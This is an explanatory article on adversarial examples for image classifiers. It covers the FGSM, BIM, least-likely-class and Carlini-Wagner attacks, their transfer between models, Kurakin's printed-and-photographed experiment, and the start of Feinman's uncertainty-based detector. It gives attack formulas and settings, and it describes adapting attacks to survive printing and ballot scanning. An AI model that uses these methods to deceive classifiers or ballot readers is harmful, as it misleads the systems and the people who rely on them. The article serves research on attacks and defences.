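# Adversarial examples and their detection through model uncertainty: from Kurakin's photographed images to Feinman's detector

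## What adversarial examples are and how they are made

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually only slightly, so that a machine-learning classifier mislabels it while a person would still label it correctly. Most of the research concerns images. The standard illustration, reproduced in the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019), is a photograph of a panda that a neural network labels correctly. After an attacker adds a pattern of static too faint to notice, the same network labels the picture a gibbon with high confidence.

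The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, but the practice is older. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, trace it to 2004, when researchers fooled spam filters by deliberately changing the body of an e-mail. Those early attackers could rewrite as much of the message as they liked, but people were surprised by how little an attacker had to change to fool a neural network.

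In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) proposed two new ways of making adversarial images and measured how many still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed. They did not propose a detector, which is a rule that flags or rejects an input as adversarial instead of trusting its predicted label. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) proposed one in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*. It combines two signs: how sparse the training examples are around an input in the network's learned feature space, and how much the network's predictions vary when parts of it are switched off at random. They tested it on images made with one of Kurakin's attacks, among others. They hoped that a network that mislabels an altered image might at least be measurably unsure about it.

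### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard test set, is a grid of 28 by 28 grey pixels, or 784 numbers. A small colour picture from CIFAR-10, a standard set with ten kinds of object, has 3,072. Inception v3, the network that Kurakin and colleagues attacked, takes 268,203 numbers and assigns the image to one of the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

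The network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, adds constants, and applies a simple non-linear function, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The last layer produces one raw score per class. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax then turns them into positive numbers that sum to 1:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₖ))

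Here zᵢ is the logit of class i and k is the number of classes. The predicted label is the class with the largest p(i), and people commonly read that value as the network's confidence.

Training requires a measure of error, called the loss. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, J(x, y) = −log p(y | x), where x is the image and y its true class. The loss is about 0.01 if the network gives the true class a probability of 0.99, and about 4.6 if it gives a probability of 0.01. Backpropagation computes the gradient of the loss, a list of how fast the loss would rise or fall with a small change in each weight. Training repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

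An attacker can use the same procedure but keep the weights fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. This gradient, which the attacks below mainly rely on, shows whether making each pixel brighter or darker would increase the loss.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier returns any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular wrong label, which is harder. Attackers also need a definition of a small change, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three in common use. The L0 distance counts the pixels that differ between the original and the altered image. L2 is the straight-line distance between the two images, which can stay small when many pixels each change a little. L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel, however many others change. No one claims that any of these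 matches human perception exactly, and Carlini and Wagner left the choice of a better one to later work.

The limit on the change under L∞ is written ε (epsilon). Kurakin and colleagues measure pixel brightness from 0 to 255 and others from 0 to 1, so an ε of 16 on the first scale is about 0.06 on the second.

### From the first attack to Carlini and Wagner's

Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change, measured by L2 distance, that would make a network give an image a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel within its valid range. They solved this approximately with a general-purpose optimisation routine, trading off the size of the change against the loss for the chosen label. The method worked on every network they tried. On MNIST, changes with an average size of about 0.06 per pixel (on the 0-to-1 scale) reduced accuracy to zero. When they instead added random noise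 with a standard deviation of 1, which left the digits hardly readable, the network still classified 51% of them correctly.

The direction of a change matters far more than its size. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains this with simple addition. Suppose a classifier computes a score by multiplying each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight and adding the results. Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and an attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.01. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker brightens every pixel with a positive weight and darkens every pixel with a negative one. Each pixel then adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so the score rises by 1. If the direction is instead chosen at random for each pixel, the contributions mostly cancel. The typical shift is then √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01, a hundredth as large, even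 though each pixel changes by the same amount.

If a model's score is a weighted sum of n inputs, changing each input by ε in the direction that raises the score moves it by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of the weights. A shift of 1 can be enough to change the label. If the score is the log-odds of one class against another, such a shift can raise the probability of the wrong class from 0.38 to 0.62. The advantage over random noise of the same size grows with the square root of n, and would be about 500 to 1 at the input size of Inception v3.

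Goodfellow and colleagues turned this reasoning into an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Deep networks are not linear, but the attacker can pretend that they are in the neighbourhood of one image and take a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y))

∇J is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and "sign" keeps only its direction, +1 or −1, for each pixel. The method changes every pixel once, by ε, in the direction that raises the loss. This takes one pass of backpropagation. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a deep network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. This ε is large, but the digits are nearly pure black and white and remain legible.

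Researchers have disagreed about how literally to take the linear explanation. Tanay and Griffin, in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), proposed instead that adversarial examples arise where the boundary between two classes runs very close to the training data. A network built from ReLUs is made up of many linear pieces, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its FGSM counterpart lie on different pieces, and that a step in the FGSM direction crosses more pieces than a step in a random direction. Carlini and Wagner, however, followed the target class's logit along the straight line from an image to its adversarial version and found it close to linear, with a correlation above 0.9. The two findings are compatible, since the logit can rise almost linearly even if its slope changes slightly many times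 along the way. The linear account seems good enough to explain why one crude step works so often, but wrong as a detailed description of the network.

Kurakin and colleagues refined the single step. Their basic iterative method (BIM) starts from x₀ = x and repeats a small FGSM step:

xₙ₊₁ = Clip{ xₙ + α · sign(∇J(xₙ, y)) }

"Clip" keeps each pixel within ε of its original value and within the range 0 to 255. Kurakin and his colleagues set α to 1, so that each pixel moves by one brightness level per step, and ran the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε steps. For ε = 16, this is 20 steps. The attacker recomputes the gradient at each step, so the direction of movement can shift as the network's response changes.

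Neither FGSM nor BIM controls which wrong label comes out. On ImageNet, with its many similar classes, the result is often a dull mistake, one breed of sled dog for another. For a more striking error Kurakin and colleagues devised the iterative least-likely-class method, a targeted attack. It asks the network which class it considers least probable for the original image, calls that class ℓ, and steps towards it:

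xₙ₊₁ = Clip{ xₙ − α · sign(∇J(xₙ, ℓ)) }

The sign is negative because the attacker now wants to lower the loss for the label ℓ instead of raising it for the true label. The model might then classify an image of a dog as an aeroplane.

None of the three methods is certain to succeed on a given image, so Kurakin and colleagues tested them on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, feeding the files directly to Inception v3. FGSM halved the network's accuracy even at the smallest ε they tried, 2 out of 255. Raising ε to 32 reduced accuracy only a little further, and larger values began to destroy the image's content for people as well. The iterative methods made finer changes and caused misclassification more often. At fairly small ε, the least-likely-class method made the network misclassify most of the images it had previously classified correctly. For the rest of their experiments, they kept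 ε at 16 or below, where a viewer sees slight noise at most.

Carlini and Wagner's attack returns to searching for an altered image. It minimises the sum of the image's distance from the original and a penalty that applies until the target class's logit exceeds all the others. A constant weights the penalty against the distance, and the attacker tries many values to find a good one. The attack is slow to compute, but it typically produces the attacker's chosen label with a much smaller change than FGSM makes. Carlini and Wagner built versions for the L0, L2 and L∞ distances.

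Their penalty uses logits because its gradient then varies far less between the original image and the adversarial one. A loss built on the softmax output can be almost flat near the original image and is steep near the adversarial one. In one case they measured, the gradient of such a loss grew by a factor of about half a million between the two, so no single weighting of the two terms worked along the whole path.

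The attack has a confidence setting, κ (kappa). At κ = 0, the penalty on the label drops to zero once the target class is barely ahead, so the image sits just across the decision boundary. At higher settings, the penalty persists until the target's logit exceeds every other logit by κ. With a lead of 5, the network assigns the target class about 150 times the probability of any other class. Raising κ usually requires a somewhat larger change to the image. The setting matters a good deal for detection because it lets an attacker choose how confident the network appears in its mistake.

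Detection studies of the period also used the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which Papernot and colleagues designed for the L0 distance. It changes a few pixels, two at a time, choosing the pairs that most raise the target class's score and lower the scores of the other classes.

### Transfer, and what the attacker knows

All these methods need a network's gradient, but attackers can often do without a copy of the network they want to fool, because an adversarial example made for one model frequently fools another. Szegedy and colleagues altered images to fool one small MNIST network, then fed them to a second with fewer units per layer. The second network got 20.3% of them wrong, while random noise of greater size caused it no errors. Some examples also fooled networks that shared no training images with the one they were made for.

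Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the linear view explains why adversarial examples transfer between models. In their account, models trained for the same task end up with similar weights, so a direction that causes errors in one tends to cause errors in the other. They compared a deep network with a simple linear classifier and found that when both misclassified an adversarial image, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. Transfer is far from guaranteed, though, and depends on the attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) found that the examples networks had the most trouble learning to resist were also less likely to transfer.

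An attacker without access to a model's details can train a substitute model, attack that, and send the results to the target. This is a black-box attack, in which the attacker sees only the target's outputs, whereas a white-box attacker has the model's full details. Kurakin and colleagues assumed a white-box attacker in their main experiments and added a small black-box demonstration with a phone app.

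Attackers also differ in how much they know about a detector. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, distinguished three cases that later work has mostly kept. An unaware ("zero-knowledge") attacker makes adversarial examples to fool the classifier, without knowing that there is a detector. An informed ("perfect-knowledge") attacker also has the detector's parameters and searches for an image that gets past both. Between these is an attacker who knows the type of detector and how it was trained, but has to develop the attack on a copy they train themselves. A detector should at least catch the unaware attacker, but doing so does not show that it would catch someone who has read about the defence.

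### Confidence and uncertainty

Adversarial images often get high softmax scores, so the simplest detector, which rejects any image whose largest score is low, would often miss them. According to *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018), networks can be more confident in the wrong class on an adversarial input than in the right class on an unmodified one.

Softmax cannot indicate that an image belongs to none of its classes, because its outputs must sum to 1. It depends only on the differences between logits, which in a network made of linear pieces tend to keep growing as an input moves away from the class boundary, even in directions with no training data. Gal and Ghahramani (2015) sketched such a case in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, where a classifier assigns a point far outside the training range to a class with probability 1. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) then showed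 in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that ReLU networks almost always behave this way. An experiment in the 2014 FGSM paper illustrates the problem. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 images of random noise to a digit classifier, which assigned 98% of them to some digit with a probability above one half. Its average confidence on those images was 92.8%.

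A score near 1 therefore shows that one class is well ahead of the others, but not that the input resembles anything in the training data. Still, *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) found that the score separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs moderately well, even on a dataset where the network was justifiably uncertain about much of its training data. However, those unfamiliar inputs were not chosen by an adversary.

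In the FGSM paper, Goodfellow and colleagues also attacked a radial basis function network, an older design that responds only to inputs close to a stored template. FGSM fooled it on 55.4% of MNIST images, but its average confidence on those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean images. This hinted that a better confidence signal could help identify adversarial examples even when they fool the classifier. However, such networks generalise poorly, and attempts to build deep ones that resist attack did not train well, so they could not replace ordinary classifiers.

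Gal and Ghahramani proposed using dropout to get a better measure of uncertainty from ordinary neural networks. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units. If it is left on after training and the same input is run many times, the spread of the predictions serves as an estimate of uncertainty. They suggested that a system could hand uncertain inputs to a person, for instance in a post office that sorts letters by zip code. Feinman and colleagues went further and treated an attack as one possible cause of a higher estimate.

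They expected this for a geometric reason. Of all possible grids of pixels, hardly any look like photographs or digits. Researchers commonly assume that natural images lie on or near a thin region of the space of all images, called the data manifold, and that a classifier learns sensible behaviour only there. According to this argument, a change that means nothing to a person must push an image off the manifold, into a region the training data never covered. Feinman and colleagues state openly that this is an assumption. It is plausible, and the whole approach depends on it.

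The argument concerns epistemic uncertainty, as distinct from aleatoric uncertainty. Kendall and Gal (2017) gave this distinction its usual form in the field in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the input itself, such as a scrawl halfway between a 4 and a 9. Collecting more data of the same kind does not remove it, though measuring something new about each case might, as *JUCAL* (2026) points out. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more data should reduce it. A digit classifier should have high epistemic uncertainty when shown a photograph of a shoe.

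A hundred networks that fit the training data equally well might all give 4 and 9 a probability of one half each for the scrawl. For an unfamiliar shape, fifty might give 4 a probability of one while the other fifty give 9 a probability of one. The average prediction is an even split in both cases, but the networks disagree only about the unfamiliar shape. The standard epistemic measure, known in information theory as mutual information, captures this disagreement. It is the entropy of the average prediction (its spread, in bits) minus the average entropy of the individual predictions, which comes to 0 bits for the scrawl and 1 bit for the unfamiliar shape.

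An adversarial image is usually not ambiguous to a person, so there is little reason to expect much aleatoric uncertainty. A detector that uses uncertainty therefore has to look for the epistemic kind. Kendall and Gal reported that inputs unlike the training data can be identified from epistemic uncertainty but not from aleatoric uncertainty alone.

Recent work has made the distinction seem less clear. *Position* (2025), an article on uncertainty in language-model agents, notes that some researchers define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement while others count how many plausible models remain, and that the same state can be maximally uncertain under one definition and minimally uncertain under the other. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proved that the usual measure and the usual definition contradict each other. In Young's example, every training point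 comes from one place, where the labels are fair coin tosses, while a hidden bit determines the label in a second place. An ideal learner has exactly 1 bit of uncertainty about the label in the second place, all of it epistemic by the standard measure. More data from the first place cannot reduce this uncertainty, but one label from the second place eliminates it.

Adversarial inputs may well be in a similar position, since an attacker looks for them outside the range of ordinary data. Young also proved that disagreement among separately trained networks, a common practical estimate of epistemic uncertainty, can shrink to zero while the true uncertainty remains positive, so low disagreement does not prove that an input resembles the training data.

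### Judging a detector

Research on defences first aimed to make classifiers label altered images correctly, and detection was to some extent a second choice. Goodfellow and colleagues mixed FGSM images into the training data, a method called adversarial training, and cut a network's error on such images from 89.4% to 17.9%, though its average confidence when it failed was still 81.4%. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, appeared to reduce the success of attacks from 95% to 0.5%, until Carlini and Wagner's 2016 attack defeated it on every image they tried. By 2017, in Carlini and Wagner's judgement, no defence had classified adversarial examples correctly, and researchers had turned to detecting and rejecting them. Detection looks easier, because a detector only has to recognise that something is wrong with an image, not identify what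 it really shows. But it is also less useful, because a self-driving car that rejects the image of a road sign must still decide what to do at the junction.

The detectors discussed here compute a score for each input and flag the input if its score passes a threshold. The true positive rate, or detection rate, is the share of adversarial inputs that a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate. For example, when Carlini and Wagner tested two early detectors on CIFAR-10, the detectors could reach a 70% detection rate only by also flagging 40% of ordinary images.

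The ROC curve plots a detector's true positive rate against its false positive rate at every threshold. The area under the curve, the ROC-AUC, summarizes the detector's performance in one number. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Feinman and colleagues reported ROC-AUC and included images with ordinary random noise among the harmless inputs, so that a detector could not do well just by flagging grainy images.

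ROC-AUC is convenient for comparing methods, but it averages over all thresholds, including ones that nobody would use. For example, if the scores of harmless and adversarial inputs follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an ROC-AUC of 0.90 catches about 30% of attacks when its threshold is set to allow false alarms on only 1% of harmless inputs.

ROC-AUC also doesn't depend on how common attacks are, which can matter more than anything else in practice. Suppose a much better detector has a 95% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate, and one input in every 1,000 is an attack. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are attacks, and the detector catches 95. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless inputs, so only about 9% of its 1,094 alarms are real. For half of the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the false positive rate would have to fall below 0.1%.

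## Kurakin's experiment with printed and photographed images

In the attacks described so far, the attacker passes altered pixel values directly to the network. This can be done by uploading image files to a website, but a robot or a security camera takes its own pictures, so an attacker can only change what is in front of the lens. Kurakin and colleagues wanted to know whether small changes to an image would still fool a network that received the image through a camera.

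An ε of 16 shifts a pixel by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels. Printers and cameras cause larger shifts, which gave good reason to doubt that adversarial images would still work after being printed and photographed. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (Biton, Shams and colleagues, 2025) later measured these shifts with three cameras and an industrial printer. On average, 99.34% of the pixels in a photographed print differed from the original file. Even when nothing in the scene changed, about 78% of pixels differed between photographs taken 30 seconds apart, and the largest difference averaged about 75 levels. The percentages make the changes sound worse than they are because they count pixels that are off by a single level, but 75 levels is still several times the attacker's limit.

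On the other hand, disturbances unrelated to the network's gradient mostly cancel out, as random noise does in the weighted-sum example of Goodfellow and colleagues. Theory alone therefore could not settle whether adversarial images would still fool a network after being printed and photographed.

### The baseline on image files

Before printing any images, Kurakin and colleagues ran their attacks on the 50,000 ImageNet image files, but they plotted the results without listing the numbers. Their companion paper later that year, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, gave exact figures for an Inception v3 they had trained themselves. The model labelled 78.3% of the unaltered images correctly. BIM cut this to 31.4% at an ε of 2 and 25.9% at 16. The least-likely-class method cut it to 23.3% at 2 and 0.7% at 16. FGSM caused an error rate of about 63% to 69% for ε between 2 and 32.

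These are top-1 figures, meaning that an answer is correct only if the true class gets the highest score. For top-5 figures, the true class only has to be among the five highest, so an attacker has to push it below fifth place to cause an error.

On files at an ε of 16, then, the least-likely-class method was by far the strongest of the three attacks and FGSM the weakest.

### From file to photograph

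Kurakin and colleagues printed each clean image alongside its adversarial version, several pairs to a sheet, with a QR code in each corner. They used an office printer at 600 dots per inch and scaled every page to fit the paper. They then photographed the sheets by hand with a Nexus 5x phone. Software located the four QR codes, warped the photograph until the codes sat at fixed positions, and cut out the individual images at their original size. The researchers discarded any photograph in which the software missed a code, typically losing 3% to 6% of the images. Inception v3 then classified the cropped images.

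Kurakin and his colleagues deliberately did not control the lighting, angle or distance carefully, because small variations in these might destroy a pattern that depends on exact pixel values. They worked in normal indoor light with the phone pointed roughly straight at the page, and did not seek out difficult conditions.

The clean images served as a control, because printing and photographing reduced accuracy somewhat even without an attack. In one batch, Inception v3 correctly labelled 85.3% of the clean files but only 79.8% of the photographs of them.

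Kurakin and colleagues used 102 images in each condition and chose them in one of two ways. In the average case they picked images at random, so the set included some on which the attack had failed and others that the network mislabelled even before the attack. In the prefiltered case they kept only images that the network classified correctly when clean and incorrectly after the attack, by both the top-1 and the top-5 measure, and with a confidence above 0.8. The prefiltered case represents an attacker who can choose the picture and who checks on a computer that the attack has worked before printing it.

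### The destruction rate

To measure how much of an attack the camera undoes, Kurakin and colleagues defined the destruction rate. It is the share of successful adversarial images that a transformation, such as photographing, returns to the correct label:

d = Σ c(xₖ) · [1 − c(x′ₖ)] · c(T(x′ₖ)) / Σ c(xₖ) · [1 − c(x′ₖ)]

Here xₖ is a clean image, x′ₖ is its adversarial version and T is the transformation. The function c equals 1 if the network labels its input correctly and 0 otherwise. The denominator is the number of images for which the network labels the clean version correctly and the adversarial version incorrectly. The numerator is the number of these images whose adversarial version is labelled correctly after the transformation.

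Suppose an attacker alters 100 images, 80 of which the network labels correctly when clean. The attack makes the network mislabel 50 of those 80. After the images are printed and photographed, the network labels 20 of the 50 correctly again, so the destruction rate is 20/50, or 40%. The calculation excludes the 20 images that the network mislabelled from the start and the 30 that it still labelled correctly after the attack.

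A weak attack can have a low destruction rate. If an attack fools the network on only two images out of 100, and the network still misclassifies both after they are photographed, the destruction rate is zero. The prefiltered case avoids this problem because it includes only images on which the attack succeeded. The destruction rate in this case is the network's accuracy on the photographed adversarial images.

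### What survived the camera

At an ε of 16, Inception v3 had the following top-1 accuracy on adversarial images, so lower numbers mean a more successful attack:

| Attack | Average case, files | Average case, photographs | Prefiltered case, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM ("fast") | 36.3% | 36.4% | 5.1% |
| BIM | 28.4% | 49.0% | 60.0% |
| Least-likely-class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 87.5% |

In the average case, the network's accuracy on FGSM images was practically the same for the photographs as for the files. Photographing restored some correct labels, with a destruction rate of 12.5%, but the network mislabelled about as many others that it had labelled correctly as files.

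The prefiltered case gives the clearest evidence that adversarial examples can work in the physical world. The network correctly labelled only 5.1% of the photographed FGSM images, compared with 81.8% of the clean images photographed on the same sheets, a gap too large for printing and photographing alone to explain.

Kurakin and colleagues concluded that an attacker using FGSM at this ε on arbitrary images could expect about two thirds of the photographs to cause a top-1 error and about one third to cause a top-5 error. The network also mislabelled about 20% of the clean photographs, so the attack itself added about 43 percentage points to the top-1 error.

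Photographing the printed images greatly weakened the iterative attacks. The least-likely-class method, the strongest attack on the files, had fooled the network on 99% of them. The network labelled 60% of the photographs from this method correctly, more than for any other attack.

The destruction rates show the same order across all four sizes of perturbation:

| Attack and choice of images | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
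|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, average | 61.1% | 46.7% | 33.3% | 12.5% |
| FGSM, prefiltered | 49.5% | 32.4% | 14.6% | 5.1% |
| BIM, average | 71.7% | 52.4% | 52.1% | 40.4% |
| BIM, prefiltered | 80.8% | 77.5% | 64.7% | 60.0% |
| Least-likely-class, average | 82.1% | 90.3% | 86.3% | 72.2% |
| Least-likely-class, prefiltered | 93.1% | 91.9% | 88.9% | 87.5% |

Larger perturbations generally survived better, most clearly with FGSM. Small differences in the table mean little, because with about 100 images, a rate near 50% is uncertain by roughly 10 percentage points in either direction. The average-case rates are based on even fewer images, about 50 for FGSM at an ε of 16, because they include only successful attacks. But the prefiltered rates of 5.1%, 60.0% and 87.5% are too far apart to be due to chance.

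### Why confident mistakes were fragile

Selecting images on which the attack had already worked with high confidence made FGSM more successful after photographing but, unexpectedly, made the iterative attacks less successful. The network correctly labelled 49.0% of the randomly chosen BIM images after photographing, compared with 60.0% of the selected ones. For the least-likely-class method, accuracy rose from 60.0% on random images to 87.5% on selected ones.

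This comparison is not quite fair, because the average case includes images that the network mislabels even without an attack, and prefiltering removes them. But the destruction rate, which excludes such images in both cases, also rises with prefiltering, from 40.4% to 60.0% for BIM and from 72.2% to 87.5% for the least-likely-class method.

Kurakin and colleagues had not expected this result. They explain that iterative attacks often reach very high confidence through subtle patterns in which the changes to many pixels depend on one another. Because an iterative attack recomputes the gradient at every step, it can end up with a combination that works only if the pixel values stay nearly exact, and printing and photographing an image alters those values.

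They did not test this explanation directly, but results in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* fit it. The researchers made adversarial images for one of four Inception networks, kept those that fooled it, and tried them on the other three networks instead of photographing them. At an ε of 16, between 47% and 59% of the FGSM images also fooled another network, compared with 30% to 46% of the BIM images and 9% to 15% of the least-likely-class images. The three attacks ranked in the same order in the camera experiment. The paper suggests that iterative attacks may overfit to the parameters of the network they are made for, but does not test this idea either.

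Whatever the cause, a network's high confidence in a wrong label was a poor predictor of whether the error would persist after the image was printed and photographed. Some of the errors the network made most confidently on digital images disappeared when it classified photographs of the printed versions.

### Brightness, blur and compression

Photographing an image changes many of its properties at once. To separate their effects, Kurakin and colleagues applied one change at a time to image files, using 1,000 randomly chosen validation images and an ε of 16. They varied the brightness and contrast, blurred the images, added random noise, or compressed them as JPEGs, and calculated the destruction rate for each change at different strengths.

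Changing the brightness or contrast had little effect. The destruction rate stayed below 5% for FGSM and BIM and below 20% for the least-likely-class method. This makes sense because adding the same amount to every pixel preserves the differences between pixels, and changing contrast scales those differences by the same factor. The attacker's pattern therefore survives, except where pixels reach pure black or white.

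Blur, noise and JPEG compression had much higher destruction rates, up to 80% or 90% for the iterative attacks. Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, so if the attack has brightened one pixel by 16 levels and darkened the next by 16, the two changes largely cancel. JPEG compression also discards fine detail. FGSM images again had the lowest destruction rates and least-likely-class images the highest, and no transformation destroyed every adversarial example.

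Newer work has found similar effects in classifiers that try to tell AI-generated images from real photographs. Attackers can alter a generated image so that it passes as real. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for such classifiers, tests how well these attacks withstand JPEG compression at a quality setting of 75. Against classifiers based on CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, compression reduced the success rate from 86.5–97.6% to 45.2–67.2%. Against convolutional networks, a family that includes Inception v3, the attacks remained mostly effective, succeeding 55.6–83.2% of the time after compression. A larger ε made the attacks more robust to compression, as in Kurakin's experiment.

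*Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) shows that compressing or blurring every image before classifying it helps only a little. Light JPEG compression, at a quality setting of 90, slightly improved the performance of three detectors of AI-generated images under attack. Stronger compression weakened the detectors more than it weakened the attack.

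### The phone app

Kurakin and colleagues demonstrated a black-box attack using a picture of a washing machine from the dataset. They made adversarial versions with ε = 4 and ε = 8 and printed them along with the clean picture. They then viewed the prints through the TensorFlow Camera Demo, a phone app that classifies camera images using a different network from the one they had attacked. The app recognised the washing machine in the clean print and mislabelled both adversarial prints.

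These images had to fool a different network from the one they were made for, even after being photographed. The demonstration shows that this can happen, but it used only one picture, so it cannot show how often. The transfer figures suggest that an attacker without access to the model would fail on many images even before printing them.

### Limits of the experiment

All the photographs show flat sheets of paper, indoors and from nearly straight ahead. Wiyatno and colleagues note in their review that such printed examples seem to work only in these limited settings, and that the experiment did not cover a wider range of transformations. A camera on a moving car records objects from changing distances and angles. Later researchers built road signs, patches and three-dimensional objects to deal with those conditions.

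The measured rates also come from one network, and other networks can behave differently on paper. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, studied six models that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. They imagined a dishonest printing company that prints bubbles that look empty but are counted as votes. On files, an ε of 16 was enough to make all six models read every blank bubble in the test as marked. The researchers then printed 500 altered bubbles on a laser printer and scanned them. This weakened the attack drastically, partly because laser printers imitate grey with patterns of black dots. A model's vulnerability on files did not predict its vulnerability on paper. Two models remained very susceptible, a simple linear classifier and a newer network type called CaiT, but others that had been highly vulnerable on files, such as the convolutional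 network VGG-16, were not especially vulnerable on paper.

Mahmood and colleagues point out that a 5% success rate could be enough to change the result of some elections, and that a printer can use one successful image on every ballot. An average over many images therefore understates what an attacker could do by testing many images and choosing the best. Kurakin's prefiltered case partly accounts for this, but it selects images by how well they fool the network as files. An attacker could instead print and photograph a batch and keep only the images that still fool the network.

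More importantly, Kurakin's attacks took no account of the printer or camera. The high destruction rates for BIM and the least-likely-class method therefore come from attacks that optimised only the digital file. Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, repeated the experiment on a different network (ResNet-50), using an ordinary office laser printer and an iPhone. They compared attacks that ignored the printer and camera with attacks that took them into account.

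In the adapted attack, the researchers print and photograph the current version of the image at every step and calculate the network's loss on the photograph. They can't backpropagate through printing and photographing, so they update the file as if these steps had changed nothing. This works because brightening a pixel in the file usually brightens the same spot in the photograph, and attacks such as FGSM and BIM need only the direction of the change.

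They tested this on six images. Without an attack, the network labelled five of them correctly, both as files and as photographs. After an iterative attack closely related to BIM, it labelled none of the files correctly at every ε from 2 to 16. When they printed and photographed the attacked images, the network still labelled two or three of the six correctly. After they included the printer and camera in the attack, it labelled none of the photographs correctly at an ε of 4, 8 or 16. FGSM with the same adaptation achieved this only at 16. The adapted iterative attack worked less well on files, where the network still labelled at least three images correctly.

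Six images are too few to estimate a success rate, and Xu and colleagues used the same printer and phone to make the images and to test them, so another camera might undo the effect. But their result makes it hard to regard the camera as a defence. Iterative attacks did poorly in Kurakin's experiment at least partly because they were designed for digital files, and an attacker who designs for the photograph can regain much of the effectiveness lost when the image is photographed.

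Kurakin and colleagues' tables record only whether the network labelled each photograph correctly, because they were not testing a detector. They did not report how confident the network was in its mistakes or measure its uncertainty in any other way, so the experiment cannot show whether a detector would have flagged the adversarial images that still fooled the network after being photographed.

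## The two signals in Feinman's detector

Both signals in Feinman's detector depend on the assumption that adversarial images lie off the data manifold.

### Where an adversarial image might lie

Moving a picture of a 3 along the manifold can turn it into an 8, which changes its true label. An attack changes only the label the network assigns, so Feinman and colleagues infer that it must move the image off the manifold.

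The inference has a gap, because a digit can move some way along the manifold and still be a 3, and a network can get that 3 wrong. Feinman's own CIFAR-10 network mislabelled about 17% of unaltered test pictures, which surely lie on the manifold. If an attacker turned a correctly labelled picture into another natural picture that the network mislabels, a detector of off-manifold inputs would miss it. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, also build on the idea that adversarial examples lie off the manifold, but they call it a hypothesis. Wiyatno and colleagues give it as one explanation of adversarial examples and draw a comparison with optical illusions, which also rely on inputs unlike those the visual system normally receives.

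Even if the assumption holds, an image can lie off the manifold in different places, and Feinman and colleagues consider three. Suppose an attacker has altered a 3 so that the network labels it 8. The altered image may lie far from all genuine 8s. A classifier divides the whole space of images, including the empty parts, so a point can fall on the 8 side of the boundary without being near any 8.

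The image may instead lie close to the genuine 8s, though not among them, and well away from the boundary. Feinman and colleagues draw this case as a pocket in the region of the 8s, an idea they take from Szegedy and colleagues. They concede that an image in such a pocket is very difficult to detect.

The image may instead lie close to the 3s, the 8s and the boundary between them. This might happen if the attacker stopped as soon as the label changed.

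### Density among learned features

A detector can check whether an image labelled 8 is close to the genuine 8s by measuring its distance from them. Distances between raw pixels are unreliable for this, because moving a digit two pixels to the left completely changes many pixel values, even though a person still sees the same digit. Smith and Gal add that density models are hard to build for inputs with as many dimensions as an image.

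Feinman and colleagues therefore measured distances in the network's last hidden layer. This layer turns each image into a manageable list of numbers, its features, from which the network computes the logits. They also expected the classes to have simpler shapes there, because regions that curl around one another in pixel space should become flatter and easier to tell apart as an image passes through the layers. That must be true to some extent, since the network separates the classes using only weighted sums of these features.

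The detector then computes a kernel density estimate, a score of how closely training examples of the predicted class surround the image:

K(x) = Σ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²)

Here φ(x) is the list of features for image x, and the sum runs over all training images xᵢ whose label matches the network's prediction for x. The double bars denote straight-line distance. Each of these images contributes a value between 0 and 1, close to 1 if its features nearly match those of x and close to 0 if their distance is large relative to the bandwidth σ (sigma).

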